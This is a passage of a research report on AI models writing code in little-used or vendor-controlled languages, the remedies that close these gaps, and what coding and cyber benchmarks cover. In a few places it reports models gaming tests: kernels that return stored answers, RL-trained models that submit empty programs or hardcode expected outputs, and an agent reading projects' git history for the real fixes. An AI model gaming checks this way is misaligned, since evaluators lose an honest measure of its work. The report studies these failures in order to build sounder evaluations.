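| Softmax | Reduction, which combines many numbers | 100% |
| Addition followed by RMSNorm | Fusion, which joins two operations in one kernel | 56% |
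| Adding a bias | Broadcast, which applies a small array across a larger one | 0% |

Every type except normalisation has only one operator, so the 56% comes from one fused operator and the 0% from one broadcast operator. These results don't show that models can never write other kernels of those types.

LayerNorm provides the clearest evidence that knowledge was missing. Without notes, no attempt succeeded. A description of how Ascend C programs work raised the success rate to 40%. Then adding a list of hardware rules raised it to 60%, an example to 80%, and the full notes to 90%. Qiu and colleagues say that the hardware rules contributed the most, but in their table the description added 40 points and the rules added 20. The rules might have added more or less if the model had received them first.

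In *AscendCraft*, Wen, Ge and colleagues (2026) instead created a simpler language that hides the alignment rules but keeps the steps of copying in, computing and copying out. A model first writes the kernel in this language and then translates it into Ascend C in stages. This method produced correct kernels for 90.4% of the tasks, apparently 47 of 52. Earlier models writing Ascend C directly had produced correct kernels for less than 5%.

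Models can't have seen much public code in a language that researchers just invented, so this result suggests that Ascend C's complexity causes some of the failures. It doesn't show how many, because experts also wrote examples for each category of operator, which gave the models knowledge as well as a simpler notation. The new language also resembles Triton, a Python-based language for programming AI chips that has plenty of public code, so the models may have done well partly because it looked familiar.

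The most recent results suggest that missing knowledge is the main cause. In *From Experience to Expertise*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the GLM-5.2 model on 88 Ascend operators. The model solved 42% when it could repair its work on each operator but kept nothing from one to the next, and 95% (84 operators) when it also kept and sorted its experience. On the hardest level, its success rate rose from 6% to 89%. The language was equally complex in both cases, so complexity alone can't have caused most of the original failures.

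The two causes can combine in attention kernels. One such kernel failed in all eight of Qiu and colleagues' set-ups. It needs a table with a row and a column for every token, and the chip's 200-kilobyte working memory can hold such a table for only about 320 tokens at 16 bits per number. The programmer must therefore split the calculation into pieces, which is difficult on any chip. Yet Fan and colleagues' system wrote a related attention kernel that worked and was 23 times as fast as the standard one. Attention kernels are therefore hard to write in Ascend C, but a capable model with enough experience can manage at least some of the work.

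#### What a passing score leaves out

A correct kernel is useful only if it is also fast, and these studies report speed separately. In *AscendCraft*, 46% of the kernels ran at least as fast as PyTorch's standard versions. In Fan and colleagues' study, 87% of GLM-5.2's correct kernels were faster than the standard ones. A team planning to use a model for this work therefore needs figures for both correctness and speed.

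Models can also cheat on such tests. Gao and colleagues describe kernels that call an existing library instead of doing the calculation, or that return a correct answer already in memory. CANN Bench is designed to block these tricks, and adds 80 hidden test cases per operator to the 20 public ones. Zheng and colleagues also screened for cheating, which makes their comparison of the two platforms more trustworthy.

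Faulty code seems more likely to compile when a model writes in a scarce language whose syntax closely resembles that of a common one. AMD's HIP language borrows much of its design from CUDA. According to *AMDKernelVault* (2026), when GPT-5 translated PyTorch operators into HIP, 75.5% of its kernels compiled but only 24.0% were correct. In Ascend C, only 24% of GPT-5.2's first attempts at the simple tasks compiled. The tasks and models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Some of the faulty code that compiles may fail silently, which means it runs without an error message but gives the wrong answer.

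### Chip design: hardware description languages

Engineers design digital chips in hardware description languages such as Verilog and VHDL. Code in these languages describes a circuit, whose parts all work at the same time. Suppose one line copies *b* into *a* and the next copies *a* into *b*. In Python, both variables end up with the old value of *b*. In Verilog, with the usual notation for clocked circuits, the two lines take effect together and swap the values. A model that writes Verilog as if it were Python could therefore produce code that compiles but describes the wrong circuit.

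Chip design languages such as Verilog are open standards, but companies such as Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens own the main commercial design tools. Trade secrecy and factories' confidentiality agreements keep most commercial designs private. Much of the public Verilog code comes from students, universities and open processor projects, so it may not teach a model how a commercial design team works.

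*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 783 problems written by experienced hardware engineers. The problems cover 13 kinds of work, including writing circuits, finding bugs and checking designs. No model scored above 34% on its first attempt at the code-writing tasks. The tests relied largely on open-source tools, so other researchers can repeat much of the work without a commercial licence.

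This score alone is weak evidence that scarce code caused the failures. OpenAI's GPT-4o had already solved 63% of the problems in an updated version of VerilogEval, an older and easier test. Both tests use the same language, so the difficulty of the new tasks must explain a good part of the lower scores. VerilogEval's problems also come from a teaching website, and models may have seen solutions to them. Neither test includes matched tasks in a widely used language such as Python, and these would be hard to write because a circuit has no direct equivalent in Python. Models may also score lower because they lack knowledge of the field, as seemed to happen on IndustryCode's semiconductor problems.

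A better test of scarcity is to train a model on a firm's private material and see what improves. Nvidia did this in *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023), using its internal design documents and code to train versions of Meta's Llama 2. The largest version beat GPT-4 at answering engineers' questions and writing scripts for chip-design tools, and roughly matched it at summarising bug reports.

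The result shows that private data can give a modest model an advantage over a much stronger one. But the questions and scripts concerned Nvidia's own designs and tools, and GPT-4 could have learned little about those from public sources. None of the three tasks required the model to write a circuit. ChipNeMo is therefore good evidence that a model can learn about its owner's work from private data, but weaker evidence that this data would make it a better chip designer elsewhere.

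### Factory control: programmable logic controllers

The controller in the bottling plant runs its program in a loop. It reads every sensor, works through the program once, sets the motors and valves, and starts again, typically within milliseconds. Whatever the program stores in one pass affects the next, so to test it properly, an evaluator has to follow it over time and check what happens when a sensor fails or someone presses the emergency stop.

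The international standard, IEC 61131-3, defines several languages for these programs:

- **Ladder diagram** looks like the wiring of electrical relays.
- **Function block diagram** connects ready-made routines with lines.
- **Sequential function chart** shows the steps of a process and the conditions for moving between them.
- **Structured text** is ordinary typed code.

An older text language, instruction list, has largely fallen out of use. Vendors such as Siemens, Rockwell and Mitsubishi add their own functions and variations, so a program for one company's controller may not run on another's.

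*AutoPLC* (2025) reports one of the largest tests so far, with 914 structured text tasks. The test ran on vendors' own software: Siemens' TIA Portal, and CODESYS, which many controller makers use. More than 90% of the programs compiled, but the system gave the models each vendor's function library and relevant examples, and used the vendor's software to find and fix errors. The result therefore shows what a model can do with a vendor's tools and documentation, and is a poor guide to what it learned in training.

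Compiling is also a low standard for code that controls a machine that can injure someone. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that stops a conveyor when a worker presses the emergency button and restarts it only after an operator reset. A program that restarts the conveyor as soon as the worker releases the button would still compile. Experienced engineers reviewed some of AutoPLC's output and judged it useful, but expert review is no substitute for testing the code on a machine or in a realistic simulation.

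*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) checked behaviour more directly, but with free substitutes for vendors' tools: an open-source compiler and a model checker, a program that searches for any sequence of events that would break a stated rule. Such a rule might forbid the conveyor from restarting before a reset. The full method raised the success rate from 47% to 72%. A free compiler can't confirm that a program will work with a particular vendor's functions, so this test and AutoPLC's each cover something the other misses.

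Scarcity probably explains some of the remaining weakness, such as the gaps Kersting and Rummel found in models' knowledge of function blocks. Other failures would occur however much code vendors published. A model can't determine which sensor is wired to which input in the bottling plant without the wiring plan, for example. Both tests used structured text, but many engineers prefer the graphical languages, so a good score may not apply to the programs a plant runs.

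### The four fields compared

The table gives the most useful result for each field. The scores come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the fields by difficulty.

| Field | Who owns the platform | Why little code is public | What the tests ran on | Result | Evidence that scarcity is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business software | SAP owns ABAP; COBOL is an open standard, used mainly on IBM mainframes | Customers keep their own business code | SAP's own system for ABAP; a free compiler for COBOL | ABAP: 19–24% on the first attempt and 75–77% after five rounds of feedback, for the two best models. COBOL: 9% for GPT-4 | Moderate: most ABAP failures were syntax errors, but the study had no matched Python test |
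| AI chips | Huawei owns Ascend C | The platform has fewer outside users than CUDA, and some code sits on a separate site under Huawei's licence | Huawei's chips | GPT-5.2 solved 14% of simple tasks, against 92% in CUDA | Strong: the tasks matched and added knowledge closed most of the gap, though Ascend C is also harder to write |
| Chip design | The languages are open; vendors own the main tools and factories own their process files | Designs are trade secrets, and contracts restrict sharing | Largely open-source tools | At most 34% on code-writing tasks | Weak: the tasks were hard and had no equivalent in a common language |
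| Factory control | Each controller vendor owns its tools and functions | Plant owners and their suppliers keep the programs | Vendors' software for compiling; free tools for checking behaviour | Over 90% compiled with vendor documentation and repair; 72% succeeded in the test with free tools | Moderate for vendors' functions, weak for the standard languages; many failures may come from missing facts about the plant |

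## Finding out how quickly a gap can be closed

A weak score shows what a model could do under one set of conditions. Feedback from SAP's system quadrupled GPT-5's score on the ABAP tasks, and extra notes on Ascend C also helped models a great deal. Before concluding that a weakness will last, a forecaster should try the cheap remedies and work out whether anyone is likely to pay for the expensive ones.

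The table lists the remedies roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Remedy | Who can apply it | How often the toolchain has to run |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and examples in the prompt | Any user | Never |
| Compiler and test feedback | Any user who has the toolchain | Several times per task |
| Fine-tuning on existing code | Anyone who can train the model | Not during training |
| Further pre-training on existing code | Anyone who can train the model's base version | Not during training |
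| Synthetic examples checked by running them | Anyone who can train the model and run the toolchain | Thousands of times |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Anyone who can train the model and run the toolchain | Thousands of times, sometimes over 100,000 |

A simple way to compare remedies is to calculate how much of the gap each one closes:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (score in a common language − score before).

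If a model scores 5% in a language with little public code, 40% in that language with the remedy, and 75% in Python, the remedy has closed half of the gap. All three scores should come from the same model and matched tasks.

### Documentation and examples in the prompt

A user can put a summary of the language's syntax in every prompt, or use retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant passages of documentation or code and adds them to the prompt.

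*Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 248 tasks in Cangjie, a language Huawei released in 2024 for apps on its HarmonyOS operating system. Most of the six models were unusable without help, and over four-fifths of the failed programs contained syntax from other languages. Among the methods that change only the prompt, a 2,146-token syntax summary gave the best results for the number of tokens used. Giving the model a working Python version to translate sometimes made the results worse, because the model copied Python conventions.

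Giagnorio and colleagues tried similar methods on Gleam and MoonBit, the two new languages in their study. With five relevant examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's score on the hardest tasks rose from 0.9% to 8.1% in MoonBit, but only from 1.0% to 1.2% in Gleam. To estimate how much documentation could help at most, they also prepared a manual for each language that covered everything the test tasks required. With these manuals, Qwen 2.5 Coder solved 6.6% of the hardest tasks in MoonBit and 1.8% in Gleam.

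The manual helped much more on easy tasks. On the HumanEval exercises, it raised the same model's score in MoonBit from 11% to 32%. A forecaster should therefore test documentation on tasks as hard as the real work, and write the summary before seeing those tasks.

### Compiler and test feedback

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, measured how much running code helps beyond reading about it. They adapted 155 HumanEval exercises to Cangjie and built an agent that had up to 15 turns per task to search the official documentation, run code and submit solutions to a set of visible tests. They used a separate set of hidden tests to check whether the final program was correct.

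| Model | No help | One documentation search | Repeated searches | Agent that can search and run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3% | 40% | 47% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 46% | 53% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 59% | 66% | 82% |

Without the tools for running and submitting code, Qwen3-Max fell from 74% to 54%, about what it had scored with repeated searches alone, which is direct evidence that access to a toolchain matters. Documentation mattered too, since removing the main search tool instead also reduced the score to 54%. A weaker model with a compiler can beat a stronger model without one, since Qwen3-Max with the full agent scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with searches alone.

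Singh, Hasanbeig and colleagues compared retrieval, agents, tool calling and feedback in *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2025). Tool calling, in which a model uses outside programs, helped more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Retrieval and agents worked better in high-resource languages, probably because the models were already competent in them. Shen and colleagues similarly suggest that retrieval is limited because a model that hasn't learned a language's terms has trouble searching for them.

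Agents are not always worth their cost. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the best agent scored highest of any method but used 10 to 120 times as many tokens as a single prompt. Weaker agents did worse than the same model given only the syntax summary. The user pays for the extra tokens on every task, whereas training is mostly a one-time expense. If an agent adds 5 cents to each task, a $54 training run that works equally well becomes cheaper after about 1,100 tasks.

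To test this remedy, an evaluator can hide some tests from the model and record its score after each round of feedback. If the score is still rising at the last round, the model may score higher with more rounds.

### Further training on existing code

Fine-tuning trains a finished model on a fairly small set of examples, such as descriptions of functions paired with their code. Further pre-training resumes the model's original training, using whole files and documentation in the new language.

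Giagnorio and colleagues tried both fine-tuning and further pre-training on public code in Gleam and MoonBit. Fine-tuning could use only functions that came with a description, which left 3.6 million tokens for Gleam and 0.5 million for MoonBit. Further pre-training could use almost all the code, which came to 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on the hardest tasks.

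| Remedy | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Purpose-built manual in the prompt | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pre-training | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pre-training, plus the weight difference explained below | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Further pre-training reached an average of just over 15% across both languages and two models. But it can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers applied it to base models, which have had no post-training. This improved the models' knowledge of the language but left them poor assistants.

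They restored this ability with arithmetic on the models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts:

new weights = further-trained weights + (instruction-following weights − base weights).

The part in brackets is the change the original developer made to turn the base model into an assistant. Adding it to the further-trained model combines that change with the new knowledge of the language. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the assistant and 0.46 after further pre-training. Its new value is 0.46 + (0.53 − 0.50) = 0.49. Repeating this calculation for every weight requires no training and can be done on an ordinary processor.

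This step raised the average to just over 25%. It helped in every comparison except one, where a smaller model's score on the hardest MoonBit tasks stayed at about 20%. Qwen 2.5 Coder's final score in MoonBit was almost equal to its score in Racket, a language with far more public code. But the model had still closed only 46% of the gap between MoonBit and Python, and 37% of the gap between Gleam and Python.

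MoonBit improved more than Gleam with about half as much code, so the amount of code doesn't explain the difference. Giagnorio and colleagues point out that MoonBit's designers meant it to be easy for AI models to use. Forecasters therefore need to know more than the number of available tokens to predict how well training will work.

The best remedy may also depend on the model's size. An earlier paper, *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025), found that fine-tuning worked best for small models, while examples in the prompt worked better for larger ones. In Gleam and MoonBit, by contrast, fine-tuning beat prompting even for models with 32 billion weights. A few examples may not be enough when a model has learned almost nothing about a language.

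#### Completing code in Pharo

In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, Kier, Zaitsev and colleagues (2026) combined further pre-training with fine-tuning to teach models Pharo, a language that descends from Smalltalk and has about 2,000 public repositories. The models fill in missing code while a programmer types, so they have to be small and fast. The largest has 7 billion weights and can run on a recent laptop.

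This model roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the missing code began at a random point, as it might in everyday work. It scored 52.8% to Claude's 51.5% on one set of exercises, and 43.0% to 41.1% on another. Claude did better when the missing code was a complete unit of syntax. In real projects, Claude's code was also closer to the developers' own, scoring 83 against 76 on a 100-point similarity scale. The project results are weaker evidence than the exercises because Claude may have seen some of those projects in training, and similar code isn't necessarily correct.

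Kier and colleagues report that preparing the data, tools and tests took far more effort than training the models. They also needed Pharo itself, to load each repository into recent versions and exclude code that no longer worked. A team can reuse most of this work for a newer model, so closing the gap a second time should take less effort.

### Synthetic examples checked by running them

If little code exists, a model can write examples and the toolchain can reject the bad ones. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this method, called MultiPL-T. A model translated Python functions into Julia, Lua, OCaml, R or Racket, and the researchers kept only the translations that passed tests, which gave them tens of thousands of training examples.

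MultiPL-T needs a model that can already write some working code in the new language. Giagnorio and colleagues left MultiPL-T out of their study because their models could not translate reliably into Gleam or MoonBit. Newer methods avoid this problem by giving a strong model documentation or error messages while it writes the examples.

#### A small specialist in FORM

FORM is a free system that physicists use to process very large algebraic expressions. *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) found that even models with hundreds of billions of weights wrote no working programs on a set of 100 FORM tasks unless they had documentation.

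To create training data, Chargeishvili had DeepSeek-V4 Flash write about 10,000 programs with fully specified results. Each program then had to pass these checks:

1. The instruction contained no vague words such as "suitable".
2. FORM ran the program without an error.
3. The output was neither empty nor trivial.
4. A different model, GLM-5.2, judged that the program did what the instruction asked.

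About a quarter of the programs remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. Chargeishvili added more open-ended programs, tutorial examples, and questions and answers about the language, for a total of 4,633 examples. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor.

The small model solved 97.7% of 664 tasks with known answers. GLM-5.2, which has 756 billion weights, solved 75.5%, even though its prompt included a syntax guide and the small model's did not. The 22-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

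The comparison has important limits. Chargeishvili tested no leading closed models, such as GPT or Claude, because of the cost and because companies can change them without notice. Chargeishvili also built the tests and trained the small model, so the tests may suit what that model learned. On two smaller sets, with 41 and 22 checkable tasks, GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3, matched or beat the small model, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

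The mix of examples mattered more than their number. A version trained only on the 2,465 fully specified examples wrote programs that ran for 29% of the 100 open-ended tasks, compared with 83% for the version trained on the full mix. In an earlier version of that test, training on half of the mix worked almost as well as training on all of it. A forecaster can learn a lot from a trial with one or two thousand varied examples.

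#### Fewer error messages, more wrong answers

In *Selective Left-Shift*, Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in two programming languages, Julia and Ballerina. Ballerina was developed by their employer, the software company WSO2, and has very little public code. Fine-tuning on fewer than 1,000 examples raised the model's score on easy Ballerina tasks from 4.4% to 56.0%. Claude Code or another large model wrote the examples, and programs that passed their tests went into the training set. The result therefore shows how much a small model can learn from a small set of examples written by larger models, but not whether the same method would improve the strongest models.

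Training also changed how the small model failed. In Julia, the share of its programs with syntax or compilation errors fell from 45.9% to 0.6%, while the share that ran but gave a wrong answer rose from 2.5% to 27.7%. The model was much better overall, but more of its remaining mistakes produced no error message.

The FORM model had the same problem. When asked to add up powers of *x* in a loop, it wrote a program that ran without an error but printed only *x*⁵, because each pass replaced the previous sum. Anyone who tests a remedy should count correct results, not just programs that run. Otherwise the gap can appear to have closed when the mistakes have only become harder to notice.

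### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

This remedy needs problems and a way to mark the answers, but not example solutions. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) developed a version for almost any language whose toolchain runs from a command line. They rewrote programming problems so that a program reads input and prints an answer, which lets one checker mark programs in every language. Adding OCaml and Fortran took about an hour each.

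During training, the model makes 32 attempts at each problem. An attempt earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. If all 32 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)³².

Qwen 3 4B initially solved the Fortran training problems in only 0.09% of its attempts. If it were equally likely to succeed on every problem, it would have solved about one problem in 35 at least once, compared with four in five at a success rate of 5%. Training is therefore slow to start but speeds up as the model improves, and it can't start if the model never succeeds.

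The very low starting rate was enough for the model to improve in this case. Its score on new Fortran problems rose from 0% to 15%, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 6%. A single training run could involve testing 150,000 programs.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on Fortran solutions from Claude Sonnet 4, which brought its score only to 3%. They seem to have kept Claude's wrong answers along with its right ones, so the result is weak evidence about how well training on checked solutions would work.

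When a model almost never succeeds, fine-tuning it before reinforcement learning can solve the problem. After teaching their model basic Ballerina, Samaraweera and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise its score on harder problems from 9.9% to 25.0%. Its score on easy problems fell from 56.0% to 49.7%, so an evaluator should test both easy and harder problems.

The reward also needs careful design. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave partial credit for code that ran without errors or passed only the visible tests, models learned to submit empty programs or to write the expected answers into the code, both of which hidden tests would catch.

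### Why a closed toolchain can matter more than missing code

Little public code exists in the languages FORM and Ballerina, but researchers could run their toolchains thousands of times, which let them generate examples, discard the bad ones and measure the result. A team with some code but no toolchain can still try further pre-training, which clearly helped in Gleam and MoonBit. But the team can't use compiler feedback, checked synthetic examples or reinforcement learning, and it can't tell reliably whether the training worked.

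A model might learn how engineers use a controller from private code bought from a failed manufacturer, but the buyer would still need the controller vendor's permission to compile and test new programs.

How quickly a gap can be closed also depends on how long each test takes and what the simulator's licence allows. If testing one conveyor program means simulating the bottling line for 30 seconds in real time, testing 150,000 programs would take one simulator 52 days. Fifty simulators could finish in about a day, but only if the vendor allowed that many copies and let a program operate them. If each test took a tenth of a second, as it might with a free interpreter and short exercises, one machine could test all 150,000 in about four hours.

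A forecaster can check most of this in advance by asking:

- Can the toolchain run from a script, without a person clicking through menus?
- Does its licence allow thousands of automated runs?
- Does testing need special hardware or a simulation of a real machine?
- Can outsiders get it, or only the vendor and its customers?

If only the vendor can run the toolchain at scale, the vendor's own assistant may improve long before general-purpose models do.

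### Who would pay to close the gap

Computing can be cheap. Samaraweera and colleagues spent about $54 on processors and model fees, compared with $320 for Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' training method. Expert time usually costs more. Giagnorio and colleagues spent about 340 hours building their tests, and tests for a closed platform would probably take longer because fewer people know it.

Someone needs a reason to do the work of closing a gap. WSO2 benefits if models can write Ballerina, and Chargeishvili is a physicist in the field that relies on FORM. SAP and Huawei have much stronger commercial reasons to improve how well models write ABAP and Ascend C, and they control the toolchains. Weaknesses in those languages could shrink within a few model releases, so a forecaster should retest models on them often.

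FORM has few users compared with these products, but its toolchain was free and one expert was willing to do the work. A gap is more likely to last when a field is both obscure and closed. If the bottling plant uses a controller that its vendor no longer sells, the vendor has little to gain from teaching a model about it, and outsiders may not be able to get the tools.

A specialist model also helps only the people who use it. The FORM model is public, but a physicist who asks a general assistant for FORM code gets no benefit from it unless the assistant passes the request to it. Chargeishvili demonstrated this once, with a general model sending FORM requests to the small specialist model. A forecast should therefore specify which model people will use, and with which tools.

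## Checking which fields a safety evaluation covers

Few safety teams can retest a model in every field with every combination of tools, so they rely heavily on published scores. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, coding results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions. Published scores come mostly from fields with plenty of public code, because test makers depend on public code almost as much as model developers do.

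### Tests built from public repositories

Many of today's coding tests descend from one that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SWE-bench*. They started with about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept those that met all of these conditions:

1. The project's maintainers had accepted the change.
2. The change resolved an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request on the project's public page.
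3. The change also edited the project's tests.
4. The project installed and ran without errors.
5. At least one test failed before the change and passed after it.

About one pull request in 40 was kept, which left 2,294 tasks. A model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the change. It succeeds if its edits make the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

These are sensible conditions for a test, but the bottling plant could not meet them. Even if its owner published the code, the plant would probably have no public bug reports or automated tests, and evaluators would still need the controller vendor's software.

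Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects for SWE-bench because these tend to be better maintained, with clearer rules for contributors and more tests. Filters for training data favour the same kind of project, so the benchmark and the training data tend to miss the same fields. Coverage is narrow even within Python. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 850 tasks from the web framework Django, 386 from the algebra library SymPy and 229 from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, which together make up 64% of the benchmark.

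The same method also produces training tasks. Jimenez and colleagues collected 19,000 from another 37 popular Python packages to train their models. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) has 1,632 test tasks in seven widely used languages and comes with 4,723 tasks for reinforcement learning. Separating the training projects from the test projects, as Jimenez and colleagues did, keeps a model from training on the answers. But the training still improves models at the kind of work the test measures, and neither the training nor the test covers closed platforms.

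Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, is a different problem from a coverage gap. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the hand-checked, 500-task version of SWE-bench as "increasingly contaminated". *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports that every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the real fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. It also presents a newer test of 100 tasks that experts wrote in codebases they know, and 76 of them are private. New private tasks reduce contamination, but they close a coverage gap only if some of the experts work in the missing field.

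### Scores on public and commercial code

SWE-bench Pro includes private code, so it can show whether good scores on public projects carry over. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided its 1,865 tasks into three sets:

- 731 public tasks from 11 open-source projects;
- 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, which they keep unpublished to check later whether models have become too closely fitted to the public tasks;
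- 276 commercial tasks from 18 private codebases that belonged to startups.

All the open-source projects have copyleft licences, which Deng and colleagues expected to keep the code out of commercial training data. The licences are a weak safeguard because leading developers may train on public code whatever its licence. The startups' code is better protected because it was never public.

The table compares scores from similar test conditions. The four older models probably had the same limit of 50 turns on both sets, where a turn is one action by the agent and the response it gets. The four newer models all used mini-swe-agent, a harness through which a model reads files and runs commands. Their public scores come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, and their commercial scores come from a copy of Scale's private leaderboard that Morph, which sells coding tools, made in September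 2026.

| Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

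All eight models did worse on the commercial tasks. The newer four scored an average of 10 points lower. Each model's difference has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the one for Claude Opus 4.6 could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 came second of these four on the public tasks and last on the commercial ones, so a buyer with a private codebase could choose the wrong model by relying on the public ranking.

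Comparing scores from runs with different limits makes the difference between public and commercial tasks look much larger. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 42.7% on Scale's public leaderboard, 34 points above its commercial score, but that run allowed up to 250 turns and had no spending limit. With 50 turns and a $2 limit, the model solved 17.6% of the public tasks, so most of the 34-point gap comes from the test conditions.

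Even the fairer differences don't isolate the effect of public exposure. The startups' code may have had worse documentation or harder bugs, and nobody matched the tasks across the two sets. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends building a private mirror, which repeats a public test's collection procedure with tasks that nobody has released. The gap is then

score on public tasks − score on matched private tasks.

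A gap measured this way still combines several effects. The model's training data may have included the answers, the model may have learned the projects' conventions, or its developer may have tuned it repeatedly against the public test. A forecaster therefore cannot correct one test's score by subtracting the gap measured on another.

The public tasks also had faults. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of them were broken, most often because the tests required details that the instructions left out. The best score by then was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the model with that score must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the set. Some had tests lenient enough to accept incomplete work, and a model might have passed others by remembering the original fix. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

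Agents could also look up some answers, because the test environment included each project's full history, including the real fix. A user of mini-swe-agent reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited this on 21 of 100 tasks. According to Morph, Scale has not disclosed which leaderboard runs used a corrected version. The flaw could have inflated scores on either set, which makes the differences in the table less certain.

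Scale released a second version in September 2026, with 642 public tasks that it had checked. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4%, Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 99.1%. It lists no results for this version on commercial code. The newest scores on the startups' code are from weaker models, so the current gap between public and commercial code could be anywhere from negligible to large.

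A more recent test on company code suggests that finishing whole assignments is still difficult. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 tasks in mature enterprise repositories, with 750 requirements in total. Most of the 11 combinations of model and harness scored between 52 and 78 out of 100 for meeting requirements, but the best one fully completed 6 of the 43 tasks (14%). The study had no matching public tasks, so it can't show whether performance was affected by the code being private.

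Private code can also come from fields where public code is plentiful. SWE-bench Pro's tasks are in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. A startup's unpublished booking site may resemble thousands of public ones, and a model can apply what it learned from those. The commercial set therefore tests whether models can handle unfamiliar programs in familiar fields, but does not directly test their competence in ABAP or factory control. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which tracks models from several developers, uses the public set and has the same limitation.

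### Which systems cyber evaluations target

Developers and governments also test whether a model could help someone break into computer systems. Evaluators need targets they can legally copy, run and attack, and open-source software is the easiest to obtain.

CyberGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025, tests models on 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. Another common test, Cybench, has 40 puzzles from security competitions. Anthropic used both for its April 2026 system card, a report on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview. The company also tested the model on the Firefox browser, whose source code is public.

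The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built its own targets. One simulates a company's network and takes 32 steps, and another simulates an industrial control system. The institute reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview completed the company exercise in 3 of 10 attempts but did not complete the industrial one. It cautioned that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the industrial exercise. The result therefore gave little information about the model's skill with industrial equipment, which the exercise was designed to cover.

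The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, so success there doesn't mean that a model could succeed against a well-defended company. These results are also eight months old, and developers have since released stronger models, so the failure on the industrial exercise doesn't show that a current model would fail it.

Anyone auditing a newer system card can sort its cyber tests by target: competition puzzles, open-source programs, simulated office networks, simulated industrial systems and real closed products. It also helps to record, for each test, whether the model could read the source code and how far it got. A long list of tests may cover only competition puzzles and open-source programs.

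Testing mostly on open-source targets is less of a problem for judging how dangerous a model is than it would be for judging how reliable it is. Closed products often contain open-source components, so a model that can find flaws in public code can threaten those products too. The tests are weaker evidence about whether a model can find flaws in code the vendor wrote itself, or about what would happen to a physical machine after an intrusion.

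### Tests less tied to public repositories

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

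A task's length doesn't depend on whether a popular GitHub project contains it, so this method could in principle cover any field, but METR's tasks are largely software. A model with a 27-hour horizon on them might still fail at a change to a conveyor program that would take a plant engineer ten minutes, because the horizon applies only to the fields tested. A horizon based on a 50% success rate is also a poor guide to work where failing half the time is unacceptable.

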